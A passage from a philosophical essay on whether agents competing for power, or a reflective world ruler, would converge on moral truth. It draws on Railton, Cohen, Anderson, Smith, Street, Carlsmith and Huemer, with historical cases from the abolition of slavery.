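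How much this matters depends on how much time and effort it takes to check a successor. Error correction makes checking easy if the successor is a copy. It helps much less if the successor is a new, cleverer kind of mind, since its makers may not know how to check what it wants. The time and effort matter most where resources are unclaimed, because a competitor may take them while a careful agent is still running its tests. A singleton with no rivals could test for as long as it liked. Careless agents therefore have the advantage before a singleton forms, when the values of its founders are still at stake.

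The argument from patience works well for someone who wants to create happiness, which is worth as much if it comes later, but badly for someone who wants to prevent suffering, because suffering caused during the race can't be undone afterwards. Buhler (2023) argues that this puts civilisations that prioritise reducing suffering at a disadvantage in races to settle space. If the fastest way to expand caused a lot of suffering, they would have to slow down or act against their values, while a civilisation that cared only about the benefits would not.

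The same is true of most moral prohibitions. A general who thinks it wrong to bomb cities can't bomb them now and respect the prohibition after the war. So patience protects goals better than it protects scruples, and a contest among patient agents with many different goals might still tend to eliminate the most scrupulous agents. The tendency has limits, since enemies may surrender more readily to a general who keeps his word and spares prisoners. But if the victors were cruel because cruelty was useful, power convergence would be partly true even if they wanted many different things.

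### How injustice could cause unrest

Struggles for power do reward some kinds of truth. An army that is wrong about the range of its guns will tend to lose to one that is right, and societies with better methods of inquiry have often prospered at the expense of others. Some habits of reasoning from the European Enlightenment spread because Europeans conquered people, or because other countries adopted them to avoid being conquered. A society in a singleton could go on believing false things for a very long time because it would have no rival to exploit its mistakes. However, the factual knowledge that helps a society win does not ensure that its moral views are correct.

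In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes how struggle might also push societies towards moral truth. He starts with what is good for one person, which can differ from what that person wants. For example, a sick, dehydrated traveller may crave milk when water would be better for them. Railton takes a person's real interests to be roughly what they would want for themselves if they knew everything relevant about their situation.

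Experience tends to bring people's wants closer to their interests. A student who thinks he was born to be a mathematician takes courses in mathematics and philosophy, finds that he is happier in philosophy and changes his plans. He needn't understand why he is happier there. Railton argues that without this tendency people would not have survived, since they would never have come to want the right food or company. But he doesn't think the process is reliable. Many people never recognise some of their most basic interests, and although culture lets people learn from one another's lives, it can also teach them to want things that are bad for them.

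Railton then argues that facts about what ought to be the case can help explain what happens. Suppose a roof collapses under heavy snow, and a builder says that the rafters ought to have been thicker. This is a good explanation because roofs are supposed to stay up, there are facts about how thick the rafters must be for that, and snow brings down roofs whose rafters are too thin.

He thinks societies are somewhat like roofs. On his account, an arrangement is morally right if it would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. An arrangement that heavily discounts one group's interests tends to make that group dissatisfied. The group may then strike, riot or revolt, and those who benefit from the arrangement may decide that they would lose less by reforming it than by keeping it. Over many such episodes, societies would learn to treat people more justly, even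 if nobody set out to discover moral truths.

One could object that the word "unjust" adds nothing to the explanation, since a historian can say that people rioted because they were hungry without a theory of justice. Railton replies that a deeper explanation doesn't make a higher-level one false. Physicists can explain in terms of atoms why chemicals combine as they do, but chemists' talk of valence is still informative because it picks out a pattern. If societies that neglect people's interests regularly become unstable, then talk of injustice may pick out a pattern too.

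A more damaging objection is that unrest presses rulers to satisfy the people who can cause them the most trouble, and these aren't always the people with the strongest claims. A king who faces an angry army and a starving peasantry may quieten the country by paying the soldiers, perhaps with money taken from the peasants. Railton recognises part of this problem. He accepts that a wronged group may fail to put pressure on rulers because it is repressed, small, or ignorant of its own interests.

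### Slavery's injustice and its end

The philosopher Joshua Cohen (1997) applies a similar idea to slavery in *The Arc of the Moral Universe*, where he argues that slavery's injustice helped to end it. Enslaved people had basic interests in material well-being, control over their own lives and being treated with dignity. Slavery was unjust because it violated those interests so severely that nobody could reasonably have agreed to it. The same violation gave enslaved people reasons to run away, work slowly and rebel, which made slavery harder to sustain than systems that served people's interests better.

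Cohen adds a second route, through moral belief. On this route, some people who were not enslaved came to oppose slavery because they saw that it was unjust, and they acted on that conviction. If this happened, their belief has the kind of explanation Wiggins wanted, one that includes the belief's truth.

Slavery lasted for thousands of years, so its injustice can't have made it very fragile. Cohen claims only that injustice was one of the causes of its end. The history of abolition gives some idea of how much injustice contributed.

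Resistance by enslaved people mattered. In August 1791 they rose against their owners in Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony in the Caribbean. Two years later, French officials there, who were also facing British and Spanish invaders, declared the slaves free, largely to win their support. The government in Paris extended abolition to the other French colonies in 1794. In 1802 Napoleon sent armies to recover control. In Saint-Domingue the former slaves fought back, yellow fever killed much of the French army, and in 1804 the colony became independent as Haiti. In Guadeloupe, a much smaller colony, the French crushed the resistance and restored slavery, which lasted until 1848.

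Slavery was just as wrong in Guadeloupe as in Saint-Domingue, but the two colonies differed in the number of people who could fight, the terrain and the course of yellow fever. The injustice of slavery can explain why people in both places resisted, but not why only those in Saint-Domingue won.

Britain's abolition of slavery in its colonies is harder to interpret. At Christmas 1831, as many as 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica joined a rising led by Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon. The rebels killed about fourteen white people, and the authorities executed more than 300 rebels. The revolt made slavery look dangerous as well as cruel, but Parliament also reformed its elections in 1832, which lost the planters many of their allies there. In 1833 campaigners sent in thousands of petitions with well over a million signatures, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act that August.

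The terms of Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 reflected the strength of the parties more than the justice of their claims. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

Some historians have doubted that morality had much to do with abolition. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery largely because its Caribbean plantations were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the plantations were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, so Britain gave up something valuable.

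Britain's later conduct supports Drescher, because it is hard to see as disguised self-interest. After 1807 Britain spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading as well. The Royal Navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. In 1850 it entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and Brazil quickly closed down the trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the campaign and an average of nearly 2 per cent of its national income each year, counting higher sugar prices, lost trade and naval patrols.

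The people on the slave ships had no power over British voters, so their unrest can't explain the campaign by itself. The campaign is therefore much better evidence for the route through moral belief. But Kaufmann and Pape mainly credit Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as a sin that corrupted their own country, rather than a general concern for humanity. These Protestants had influence because governments in a closely divided Parliament needed their votes. Even if abolitionists' beliefs tracked the truth about slavery, they might have achieved far less had the two main parties been less evenly matched.

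Britain had also been one of the largest slave-trading nations in the eighteenth century, and the same navy had protected the trade. Naval power helped slavery as much as it later hindered it, depending on which convictions prevailed in Britain.

### How power distorts moral judgement

Even sincere moral reasoning may go wrong when powerful people do it by themselves. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that power biases moral judgement. People who can make others obey easily mistake what they want for what they are entitled to, and they seldom have to listen to anyone who would disagree.

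Her main example is the debate over American slavery. White abolitionists relied on the usual methods of moral philosophy, such as asking slaveholders to imagine themselves in the slave's place. These arguments persuaded few slaveholders. A defender of slavery could accept the golden rule but say it only required him to be the kind of master he would want if he were a slave. After all, it didn't require a judge to free every prisoner who wanted to go home. The rule was too abstract to correct what he already believed about slaves.

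Anderson thinks resistance by the people whom slavery excluded did more to correct such biases. When enslaved people escaped, gave lectures, sued for their freedom or took up arms, they made claims on others and showed that they were the sort of people who could make such claims. About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army during the Civil War, and white people who had thought of slaves as childlike or content had to explain why so many were willing to die to end slavery. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, said in 1857 that "power concedes nothing without a demand", and gave enslaved rebels part of the credit for emancipation in the British West Indies.

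Resistance of this kind can improve moral judgement by supplying information. Slaves know best what slavery is like, so a debate that excludes them leaves out most of the evidence. But resistance can also overturn a just settlement. After the Civil War, white Southerners fought Black citizens' new rights with fraud, lynching and armed attacks on voters. By the end of the century they had largely won, and most Black Southerners could not vote freely until the 1960s. Struggle can therefore lead away from moral truth, even if the abolitionists' success shows that it can also track it.

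The two cases differ in how each side won. Enslaved people's testimony changed minds by revealing facts about their lives, and it would have been much less persuasive if those lives had been good. Lynching worked by frightening people, and it would have worked equally well against a just or an unjust cause. Many struggles involve both persuasion and intimidation, so it is hard to say how far any particular victory counts in favour of the victors' values.

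### When the oppressed have no leverage

Each of these mechanisms requires that the oppressed can make others worse off for mistreating them, or can make others listen. A comment on *Should we expect moral convergence?* makes this point about Railton's view, suggesting that its plausibility may depend on most agents having roughly equal physical and intellectual abilities, which might not remain true in the very long run.

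Enslaved people had a little power. Their owners needed their work, so a slave who ran away or broke tools cost his owner money. They also had places to run to, such as Canada, and rival powers wanted their help. In 1775 the British governor of Virginia offered freedom to slaves who left rebel masters and fought for the king, because he needed soldiers, not because he opposed slavery. The officials who freed the slaves of Saint-Domingue had much the same motive.

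A singleton could remove every one of these advantages. Its subjects would have no other country to flee to, and there would be no enemy to recruit the discontented. If machines did the work and the policing, a strike would not hurt the rulers and a revolt would be unlikely to succeed. Rulers could also prevent dissatisfaction by designing subjects who would be content even if their real interests went unmet.

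Farm animals are already in something like this position. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them after short lives in crowded sheds. If those animals' interests matter, their treatment is a great injustice, but they can't organise a revolt or join a foreign army. So their dissatisfaction creates almost no pressure for reform, and any improvement depends on people taking up their cause.

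A singleton could instead be democratic, with elections, independent courts and a free press that its weaker members could use to put pressure on the stronger. If a singleton removed all such leverage, reform would have to come from the rulers' own convictions, as it partly did when British voters paid to free people they would never meet. But those voters had heard from former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano, who published his life story in 1789 and toured Britain to promote it. Rulers who never had to hear from their subjects would be reasoning under the conditions that Anderson thinks distort moral judgement most.

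## Whether rulers who reflect would find moral truth

Suppose a dictator of the whole world never has to hear from her subjects, but her advisers know every relevant fact, make no mistakes in logic and never flatter her. When Forethought showed people early drafts of *Convergence and Compromise*, a surprising number were optimistic about a dictator in good conditions. They thought she would work out what makes the future valuable, come to care about it and mostly succeed in bringing it about.

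Forethought calls the general version of this hope WAM-convergence, short for "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". It would happen if most people with power came to understand accurately what makes the future good, and this understanding moved them to pursue it. A lone dictator makes the "widespread" part easy, because nobody else has any power. The optimistic argument about her has five premises:

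1. There is a moral truth to find, and it is the same whoever looks for it.
2. Careful reflection would find it.
3. The dictator wants to look.
4. What she finds moves her to act.
5. Nothing prevents her from acting on it.

The argument works only if all five hold. If each were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them held would be about 33 per cent. Even at 95 per cent each, it would be about 77 per cent.

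### Smith and Sobel on fully rational people

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would all want the same things. As Hubin (1999) explains in *Converging on values*, Smith was trying to reconcile the belief that moral statements are objective with the belief that they move people to act, even though what moves people seems to be their own desires. If full rationality would give everyone the same desires, morality could be objective and still motivate everyone.

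Smith took most of his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining her options vividly. Smith added that she isn't depressed or apathetic, and that she wants her desires to form a coherent whole. None of these conditions specifies what she must end up wanting, so the claim that fully rational people would agree isn't true by definition.

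Smith doesn't expect rational people to have the same tastes. He prefers beer to wine, but he accepts that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit a good wine bar. He therefore treats the preference as part of a person's circumstances, so rational people could still agree about what to do in any given circumstances.

Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thought the best explanation was that people were using reason to converge on moral truths that are far from obvious.

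David Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, finds this unconvincing. He uses Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. A dislike of spinach is a taste, because someone who dislikes it is happy to eat it if he comes to like it. Opposition to cruelty is an ideal, since a person who holds it doesn't want to be cruel even if he comes to enjoy it. For Smith to be right, rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and have all the same ideals.

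Suppose the dictator wants to cover the planet with cathedrals. She might treat this as a taste and stop building if she lost interest, or she might want the cathedrals built even if she later found them ugly. She could know every fact about cathedrals and still not know which attitude to take, and two equally well-informed dictators might take different ones.

Sobel also doubts the evidence from history. Many of the arguments that have produced moral agreement had mistaken facts or faulty logic, or were addressed to people who were badly placed to object. Many also relied on a shared upbringing and moral vocabulary. Smith would need cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of good arguments. Sobel adds that it isn't enough for all actual humans to agree, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". If a singleton's founders had killed all dissenters, the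 resulting agreement would not be evidence for Smith's claim.

According to Smith, nobody has any reasons for action, in the sense he cares about, unless fully rational people would converge. Sobel rejects this too, because it would mean that if rational people differed, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain, or even to choose a flavour of ice cream they liked over one they found disgusting. If Sobel is right, the dictator could have excellent reasons for what she does even if she and other rational people would never converge.

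Thirty years after the book appeared, Smith (2024) conceded in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that his argument for convergence had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each makes his moral beliefs and desires as coherent as he can, studies the other's premises, and finds reasons that satisfy him for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who thinks that right actions are those nobody could reasonably object to.

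We would have to know already which moral view is correct to say which of them reasoned from good premises. But Smith hoped to use agreement among good reasoners to show that there are moral facts at all. A dictator who hired both men would receive two carefully argued reports and have no neutral way to choose between them.

Smith now has a different argument, which starts from what it is to be an agent. He says that a parasite is good as a parasite if it gets nourishment from a host, and an agent is good as an agent if it reliably does what it has most reason to do. An agent who succeeds only because other people happen not to get in the way is less reliable than one who lives among people who don't want to interfere with anyone. Smith concludes that ideal agents would want everyone to be able to learn about the world and get what they want, and would want not to interfere with others. Every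 agent would then have the same basic obligations.

Smith objects that an agent who gets his way by dominating everyone else has only fragile success, because he would fail if the others were stronger. The dictator of a singleton is a hard case for this argument, since she has made sure that nobody will be stronger. She might also admit that she falls short of the ideal agent and not mind, much as nobody minds being a poor parasite. Smith could answer that she can't stop being an agent, because even ignoring the standard is a choice. But being an agent doesn't mean she must want to be an excellent one.

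### The convergent morality thesis

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about humanity's long-term future, defends a more modest claim that he calls the convergent morality thesis. On this view, a fair share of all possible minds, including ours, would want roughly the same things if they thought their values through. The thesis doesn't require every rational mind to agree or moral realism to be true, although Cotton-Barratt thinks the intuitions that draw people to realism also support the thesis.

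He puts the probability of the thesis at around 75 per cent, up from 60 per cent two years earlier, and warns that the figure isn't robust. His evidence comes mostly from how people change their minds. He expects to move towards the views of clever people who have thought about a question longer than he has. If he had to hand over control of the universe to someone, he would care less about their current moral views than about whether they would work hard to find out what was right. He feels this more strongly about ethics than about art, but less securely than about mathematics.

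This evidence comes from human beings, who have a lot in common to begin with. Cotton-Barratt imagines one society that values paperclips above everything and another that values staples. Both might ban theft, because theft would interfere with production, but they would never agree about what to produce. He suspects that human morality is different. It may have developed to help societies feed more people and win conflicts, but he thinks moral reflection has since gone beyond those purposes. If that is right, he sees three possibilities:

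| Where reflection leads | Cotton-Barratt's estimate | What it would mean for a reflective human dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Each person ends up with significantly different values | 40% | Few other people would end up sharing her conclusions |
| Many humans agree, but other kinds of mind don't | 15% | Many humans might share her conclusions, but a reflective alien would reach others |
| Humans agree with at least some alien minds | 45% | It might matter little which reflective mind ruled |

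Agreement among humans alone gets the lowest estimate because it would need a special explanation. Human minds would have to be similar enough to reach the same views while other minds reached different ones. Forethought also considers it less plausible than people usually think. If the best futures are a very narrow target, shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone to it. Something in the world, such as the strength of the arguments, would have to lead people there, and it would probably lead aliens there too.

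Cotton-Barratt's 75 per cent is higher than the 45 per cent in the table partly because he allows for an indirect route, in which minds with different values might settle on a common aim through a kind of bargain with other minds they never meet. He admits that he doesn't understand well how this would work. If the direct route has a 45 per cent chance, the indirect one would have to succeed in more than half of the remaining cases to bring the total to 75. That is a lot to expect of such a poorly understood mechanism, and a bargain wouldn't show that its terms were morally correct. The 45 per cent is therefore the more relevant figure for the dictator.

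### Street's Darwinian dilemma

People may tend to agree when they reflect because they all inherited similar values. *Should we expect moral convergence?* points out that our preferences would have been very different if bees, lobsters or tigers had developed higher intelligence instead of our ancestors. It would be lucky if human preferences happened to be close enough to the correct ones for reflection to lead us to them.

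The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) develops this worry in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, arguing that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. People almost everywhere think they should look after their children and return favours, and chimpanzees have simpler versions of the same tendencies. If people had evolved to live more like lions, men might often feel they should kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street thinks the considered moral views of such people would be very different from ours.

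A moral realist has to explain how natural selection is related to moral truth. Street says that if they are unrelated, our values are like a boat bound for Bermuda whose course is set by wind and tides, and only extraordinary luck would bring them to the truth. When people reflect, they can only test some of their values against others. If selection has distorted all of them, people are using distorted values to look for distortions. The dictator's advisers could correct all her factual errors and still have this problem, because they would have to start from somebody's values.

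The realist might say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. Parents who feel they must protect their children do protect them, and so leave more descendants, whether or not it is true that they must. A Venus flytrap likewise gets a meal by closing on an insect, without recognising any truths. Street's explanation is simpler because it doesn't require independent moral truths.

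Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the realist's hypothesis and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Other realists look for a different connection between evolution and truth. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, assumes that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Evolution made people enjoy food, sex, friendship and seeing their children thrive, because those who enjoyed these things pursued them more vigorously. People then came to believe that the things they enjoyed were good. If pleasure is usually good, most of these beliefs are true, even though our ancestors did not have to detect any moral facts.

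Skarsaune grants that if pleasure is not usually good, many of our beliefs about value are probably false, but says realists should accept this. David Enoch offers a similar explanation in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), which Skarsaune says relies on the assumption that survival is good.

Skarsaune's reply works reasonably well against the charge that nearly all our values are wrong, provided we may assume that pleasure is good. It helps the dictator much less. The assumption supports her belief that her own pleasures are good for her, but it doesn't settle how much weight she should give to the pleasures of billions of other people. However, Skarsaune points out that people can reject some of their inherited tendencies, such as the tendency to think that outsiders count for less. If they can do this by reflecting, then reflection has some power to correct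 their values.

Street thinks we should give up the idea that moral truth is independent of our attitudes, rather than conclude that most of our values are mistaken. But if she is right about the dilemma, the optimist has to give up either the claim that an independent truth exists or the claim that reflection would find it.

The mere number of possible values is a weaker reason for doubt. A pack of cards can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways, so any particular order is extremely unlikely beforehand, yet someone who turns the cards over can be sure of their order. The draft uses this example to show that people can sensibly come to believe things that once looked almost impossible. But philosophers disagree about whether people have any comparable way to find out which values are correct.

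The draft's author hopes that rulers who reflect can find moral truth. According to the author's favourite theory, anyone who has certain experiences will see that they are good. But even if this is true, some unusual state of matter might support experiences a hundred times better than any others, and a dictator who wasn't very curious might never try them.

### Whether the dictator would look

Curiosity about what is good is less common than wanting to do good things. A dictator who wants to end hunger may have no interest in whether something else matters more. Philosophers say she wants to do good *de re*, meaning she cares about a particular thing that may in fact be good. Someone who wants to do good *de dicto* wants to do whatever is best, and would stop fighting hunger if she learned that another cause was better.

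Forethought thinks that most people today have little of the second kind of motivation. They want more of the things they like, including their own power, and don't act as though they might be profoundly ignorant about morality. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. A dictator could do the same with advisers of superhuman intelligence. If she told them to assume that her religion was true, or that only her own nation mattered, they might never question that assumption, however long and well they reasoned.

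A ruler might have decent motives for not seeking moral truth. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for a partner. After years of ethical reflection, this person might no longer justify caring more about the partner than about a stranger, and might spend the money differently. Most people would buy the present anyway, and might see the person they would become after so much reflection as a rather unpleasant alien.

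Explaining the arguments to the dictator wouldn't necessarily help. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would convince her after a million years of thought might not convince her after an afternoon's briefing, unless she already wanted to defer to a wiser version of herself. People who have just won control of the world may be especially unlikely to want that, since few of them will have won it by doubting their own judgement.

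### Whether the truth would move her

If externalists are right that moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people, the dictator might look for the moral truth, find it, and still not act on it, just as some people agree that they ought to give more to charity and then don't.

Forethought points out that if internalists are right, the dictator has a reason not to find out what she ought to do, much as some people avoid lectures about charity because they suspect they would feel obliged to give. She could tell her advisers to report on everything else.

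Forethought thinks moral realism makes this problem worse. If the moral truth doesn't depend on what people want, it may be very different from what they want. It could require the dictator to care as much about insects as about her own children, or to replace every city on Earth with something no human would enjoy. The optimist needs the truth to be independent enough of people's desires for everyone to converge on it, but the more independent it is, the less likely people are to welcome it.

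Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily close this gap. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows that there may be moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them. But a mind could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else it takes to understand those facts, so being intelligent enough to run the world doesn't guarantee being good. The thesis concerns only what is possible, however, and most people care about others to some extent, so a human dictator is a better prospect than a mind with randomly chosen goals.

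Gilbert Harman raised a similar difficulty for Smith with the example of a successful criminal who doesn't care about his victims and seems to have made no mistake of fact or logic. Smith replied that the criminal was intellectually arrogant, because he stuck to his opinion when almost everyone else disagreed. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate. Smith's theory requires every fully rational person to agree, so a single rational criminal who wasn't arrogant would refute it. A world dictator, whom no one could arrest, could be a criminal of this kind.

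A more hopeful argument relies on the dictator's wealth instead of her wisdom. People soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves, but there is nearly always someone else to help. Suppose that her satisfaction rises by the same amount each time she doubles her spending on herself, but rises in proportion to what she spends on others. Then beyond some sum, say $1 billion a year, she would rather spend the next dollar on others. Without becoming any kinder, she would give away half of her income if it were $2 billion a year and 99.9 per cent if it were $1 trillion.

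Forethought accepts that very rich people will probably spend most of their resources on whatever they don't tire of, but this needn't be altruism. The dictator might want as many galaxies as possible for her collection, as many blissful copies of herself, or ever more shrines bearing her image. She might also spend everything on a mistaken ideology. The giving of today's billionaires is not very encouraging either. Forethought estimates that their wealth could bring in about $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, roughly 6 per cent of that.

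### What could still stop her

The last premise is the one that suits a dictator best, because she has no rivals whose competition could force her hand.

A ruler's earlier decisions might prevent her from acting on her later moral conclusions. In her first year, she might set up machines to enforce her constitution permanently, so that her enemies could never undo it. If she concluded fifty years later that the constitution was unjust, she might not be able to undo it either. Rulers feel the most pressure to secure their position early on, before they have had much time to think.

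Forethought also suggests that some ideas might spread because of their psychological effects, whether or not they are true. A few might lead almost anyone who considered them to adopt them and then refuse to consider anything else. In a country with many independent thinkers, some might never encounter such an idea, or might resist it, but if only the dictator's opinion counted, one such idea could decide the future.

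### Free parameters

The optimistic argument fails if there is no moral truth that is the same for everyone. Subjectivists can still hope that ideal reflection would lead everyone to the same values, which would make a reflective dictator's values accurate by everyone's standard.

Forethought doubts that reflection would lead rulers to moral truth, because ethics has too many "free parameters". These are questions that anyone with a moral view has to answer but that facts and logic don't settle, such as what makes a life go well, whether anything matters besides how lives go, and how to weigh one good against another. Even a ruler who gets every fact right still has to decide how value adds up. Suppose she can have one flourishing galaxy for certain, or a 1 per cent chance of a thousand of them. If each galaxy is worth as much as the last, the gamble is worth ten galaxies on average and she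 should take it. If the value of galaxies rises only with the square root of their number, the gamble is worth about a third of a galaxy and she should refuse.

Methods of reflection leave choices open too. When two of the dictator's convictions conflict, she has to decide which to give up, or whether to tolerate the inconsistency. She has to decide how far to trust a strong intuition against a simple theory, and how far she is willing to move from her present values. Even moral philosophers, who do this kind of reflection professionally, disagree about all of these choices.

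A subjectivist could avoid the problem by saying that one method of reflection is correct for everybody. But *Should we expect moral convergence?* objects that this standard would be as mysterious as the objective moral facts that subjectivists wanted to avoid. A subjectivist would struggle to explain why someone who doesn't endorse the method should follow it.

### Two classical utilitarians

Agreeing on a moral theory might not be enough either. Suppose Ruth and Tom are both classical utilitarians, who think the best future is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. They also agree about every scientific question, including which physical processes produce which experiences. Forethought thinks they could still want very different futures, because they have to decide which experiences are the most pleasant, and nobody has ever had most of the candidates.

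Ruth might think that nothing is better than a simple, overwhelming ecstasy, which very small brains can produce with little energy. Tom might prefer a calm, complex delight, like that of hearing a string quartet, which takes a much larger brain. Suppose Ruth thinks a given amount of energy produces a hundred times as much value when spent on ecstasy as on calm delight, and Tom thinks the opposite. If Ruth ruled the world and followed her theory perfectly, Tom would think she had achieved 1 per cent of what was possible.

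If two people disagree about which of two experiences is better and realism about pleasure is true, at least one of them has made a mistake and might discover it. If anti-realism is true, no further fact about the experiences settles the disagreement. Forethought compares relying on shared human preferences in that case to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

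This example depends heavily on the factor of a hundred. If Tom thought Ruth's ecstasy was 80 per cent as good as his delight, he could be fairly content under her rule. Forethought's pessimism therefore rests on its view that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value the future could have. That pessimism is relative to how good things could be, so a world that Tom considered a 99 per cent failure might still be far happier than ours, by his own standards as well as Ruth's.

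If Ruth believes that Tom will never come to share her view, she may conclude that she should become dictator herself. Forethought rejects this inference, partly because she would probably gain so little by seeking power. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. In Forethought's example, this raises the value of the future by about one part in a million of what she could achieve with total power. If reflective people do tend to converge, the future is already worth much more, and she can probably do at least as much good by making it slightly more likely that civilisation survives or goes well. So she should act mainly as if convergence were possible, even if she seriously doubts it.

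### Carlsmith on idealised values

Ruth and Tom might try to settle their disagreement by having both experiences. But an overwhelming ecstasy might change Tom's brain so that he wanted nothing else. It would then be unclear whether he had learned something or become an addict. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which Forethought refers to, discusses this kind of problem at length.

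Carlsmith is sympathetic to subjectivism based on idealised values, which makes good sense of simple mistakes. A man who devotes himself to making his puppy happy would stop if he learned that it was an unfeeling robot. He has a clear goal and is wrong about how to achieve it. Most people's values are more jumbled, and the idealising process has to decide what their goals are. We can't judge the process by whether it gets their true values right, because on this view their true values are whatever the right process would produce.

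Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls Galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny flowing machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. He can't explain why to an ordinary human, except to say that it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. In the thought experiment, Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether to treat Galaxy Joe as a wiser version of himself or as an alien who happens to have started out as Joe Carlsmith.

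A smaller example is a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it. She will think she chose well either way, because she will judge her choice as an egoist if she reads the novel and as an altruist if she doesn't.

Carlsmith thinks asking whether the same method could have persuaded someone of the opposite is useful but not enough. That test wouldn't flag the novel, which might persuade only because of what it says. The test also counts against some ordinary attachments, since people who love their home town would usually have loved a different one if they had grown up there.

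The dictator also cannot ask her idealised self which process to use, because she would need to choose a process to find out what that self thinks. Carlsmith concludes that people's hypothetical selves have only as much authority as people choose to give them.

Her advisers could still be useful. They could show her what she would come to value after reading every novel, after a thousand years of solitude, or after living as each of her subjects. She would have some reason to trust these versions of herself if they all agreed. If they disagreed, she would have to choose between them using the values she held when she took power. A rival who had taken power first would have used his own values to choose.

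## What the spread of liberal values shows

We can study how real societies have changed their minds, though we can't observe a well-informed dictator reflecting for a century. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues that societies have been moving towards liberal values for centuries because those values are correct and people are slowly recognising this. If he is right, a singleton's people might keep discovering moral truths in the same way.

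### Huemer's argument

Huemer uses "liberalism" to mean a very broad outlook that most people on both the left and the right of democratic politics share. Liberals in this sense regard people as moral equals, respect the dignity of the individual, and oppose gratuitous coercion and violence. He thinks that nearly every moral philosopher today is a liberal, but that most people in history were not.

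He cites many changes. In Europe, the murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval courts could execute people for stealing cabbages or picking up sticks on the Sabbath, and investigators routinely tortured suspects. Slavery was once legal in much of the world and is now illegal everywhere. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and by about 2010 roughly half were. Attitudes changed too. Alexander of Macedon became "the Great" by conquering his neighbours, and a modern ruler who did the same would more likely be reviled.

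The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Over many centuries, societies around the world have become more liberal on many different issues.
2. This change is too consistent and too widespread to be an accident.
3. Explanations that appeal only to genes, emotions or culture can't account for it without large coincidences.
4. If liberal values are roughly correct and people have some ability to recognise moral truths, we should expect a change like this.
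5. So the best explanation is that liberal values are roughly correct and people are gradually recognising it.

Huemer supports the third premise by pointing out that attitudes changed much too fast for natural selection to explain. Racial segregation was respectable in the American South until the 1960s, and a fall in the birth rate among racists doesn't account for its loss of support. Culture can change that fast, but if people oppose slavery because their culture taught them to, we still need to explain why so many cultures began to teach that slavery is wrong.

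Huemer's own explanation relies on reformers, the people in any society who are a little less biased than the rest and notice some of its moral mistakes. Few of them can see far beyond their own culture. John Locke argued in the 1680s that the state should tolerate other religions but not atheists, because he thought nobody could trust their oaths. Once people had accepted toleration for believers, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win these debates because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or leaders.

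But education and influence don't reliably produce that result. In the early twentieth century, many American scientists, doctors and university presidents supported eugenics, and they too thought they had seen past the prejudices of their time. States forcibly sterilised about 60,000 people.

Huemer allows that moral facts may have no effects on the physical world, but he argues that the wrongness of slavery could still help explain its abolition, because an explanation need not cite a cause. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, slavery is seriously unjust, and people tend to abolish what they think seriously unjust, then we could have predicted that they would abolish slavery. This would be the kind of explanation that Bernard Williams thought we could not hope for in ethics. But we could make the same prediction by assuming only that moral beliefs tend to become more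 *liberal* and that slavery is illiberal. We can't tell from abolition which assumption is right, so the argument depends heavily on how well the rival explanations work.

### Have values really converged?

Huemer says it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved in an illiberal direction. Yet he mentions that people in ancient Greece were more likely to accept homosexuality than people in strongly Christian or Islamic communities today. On that issue, much of Europe became less liberal for many centuries before it became more liberal.

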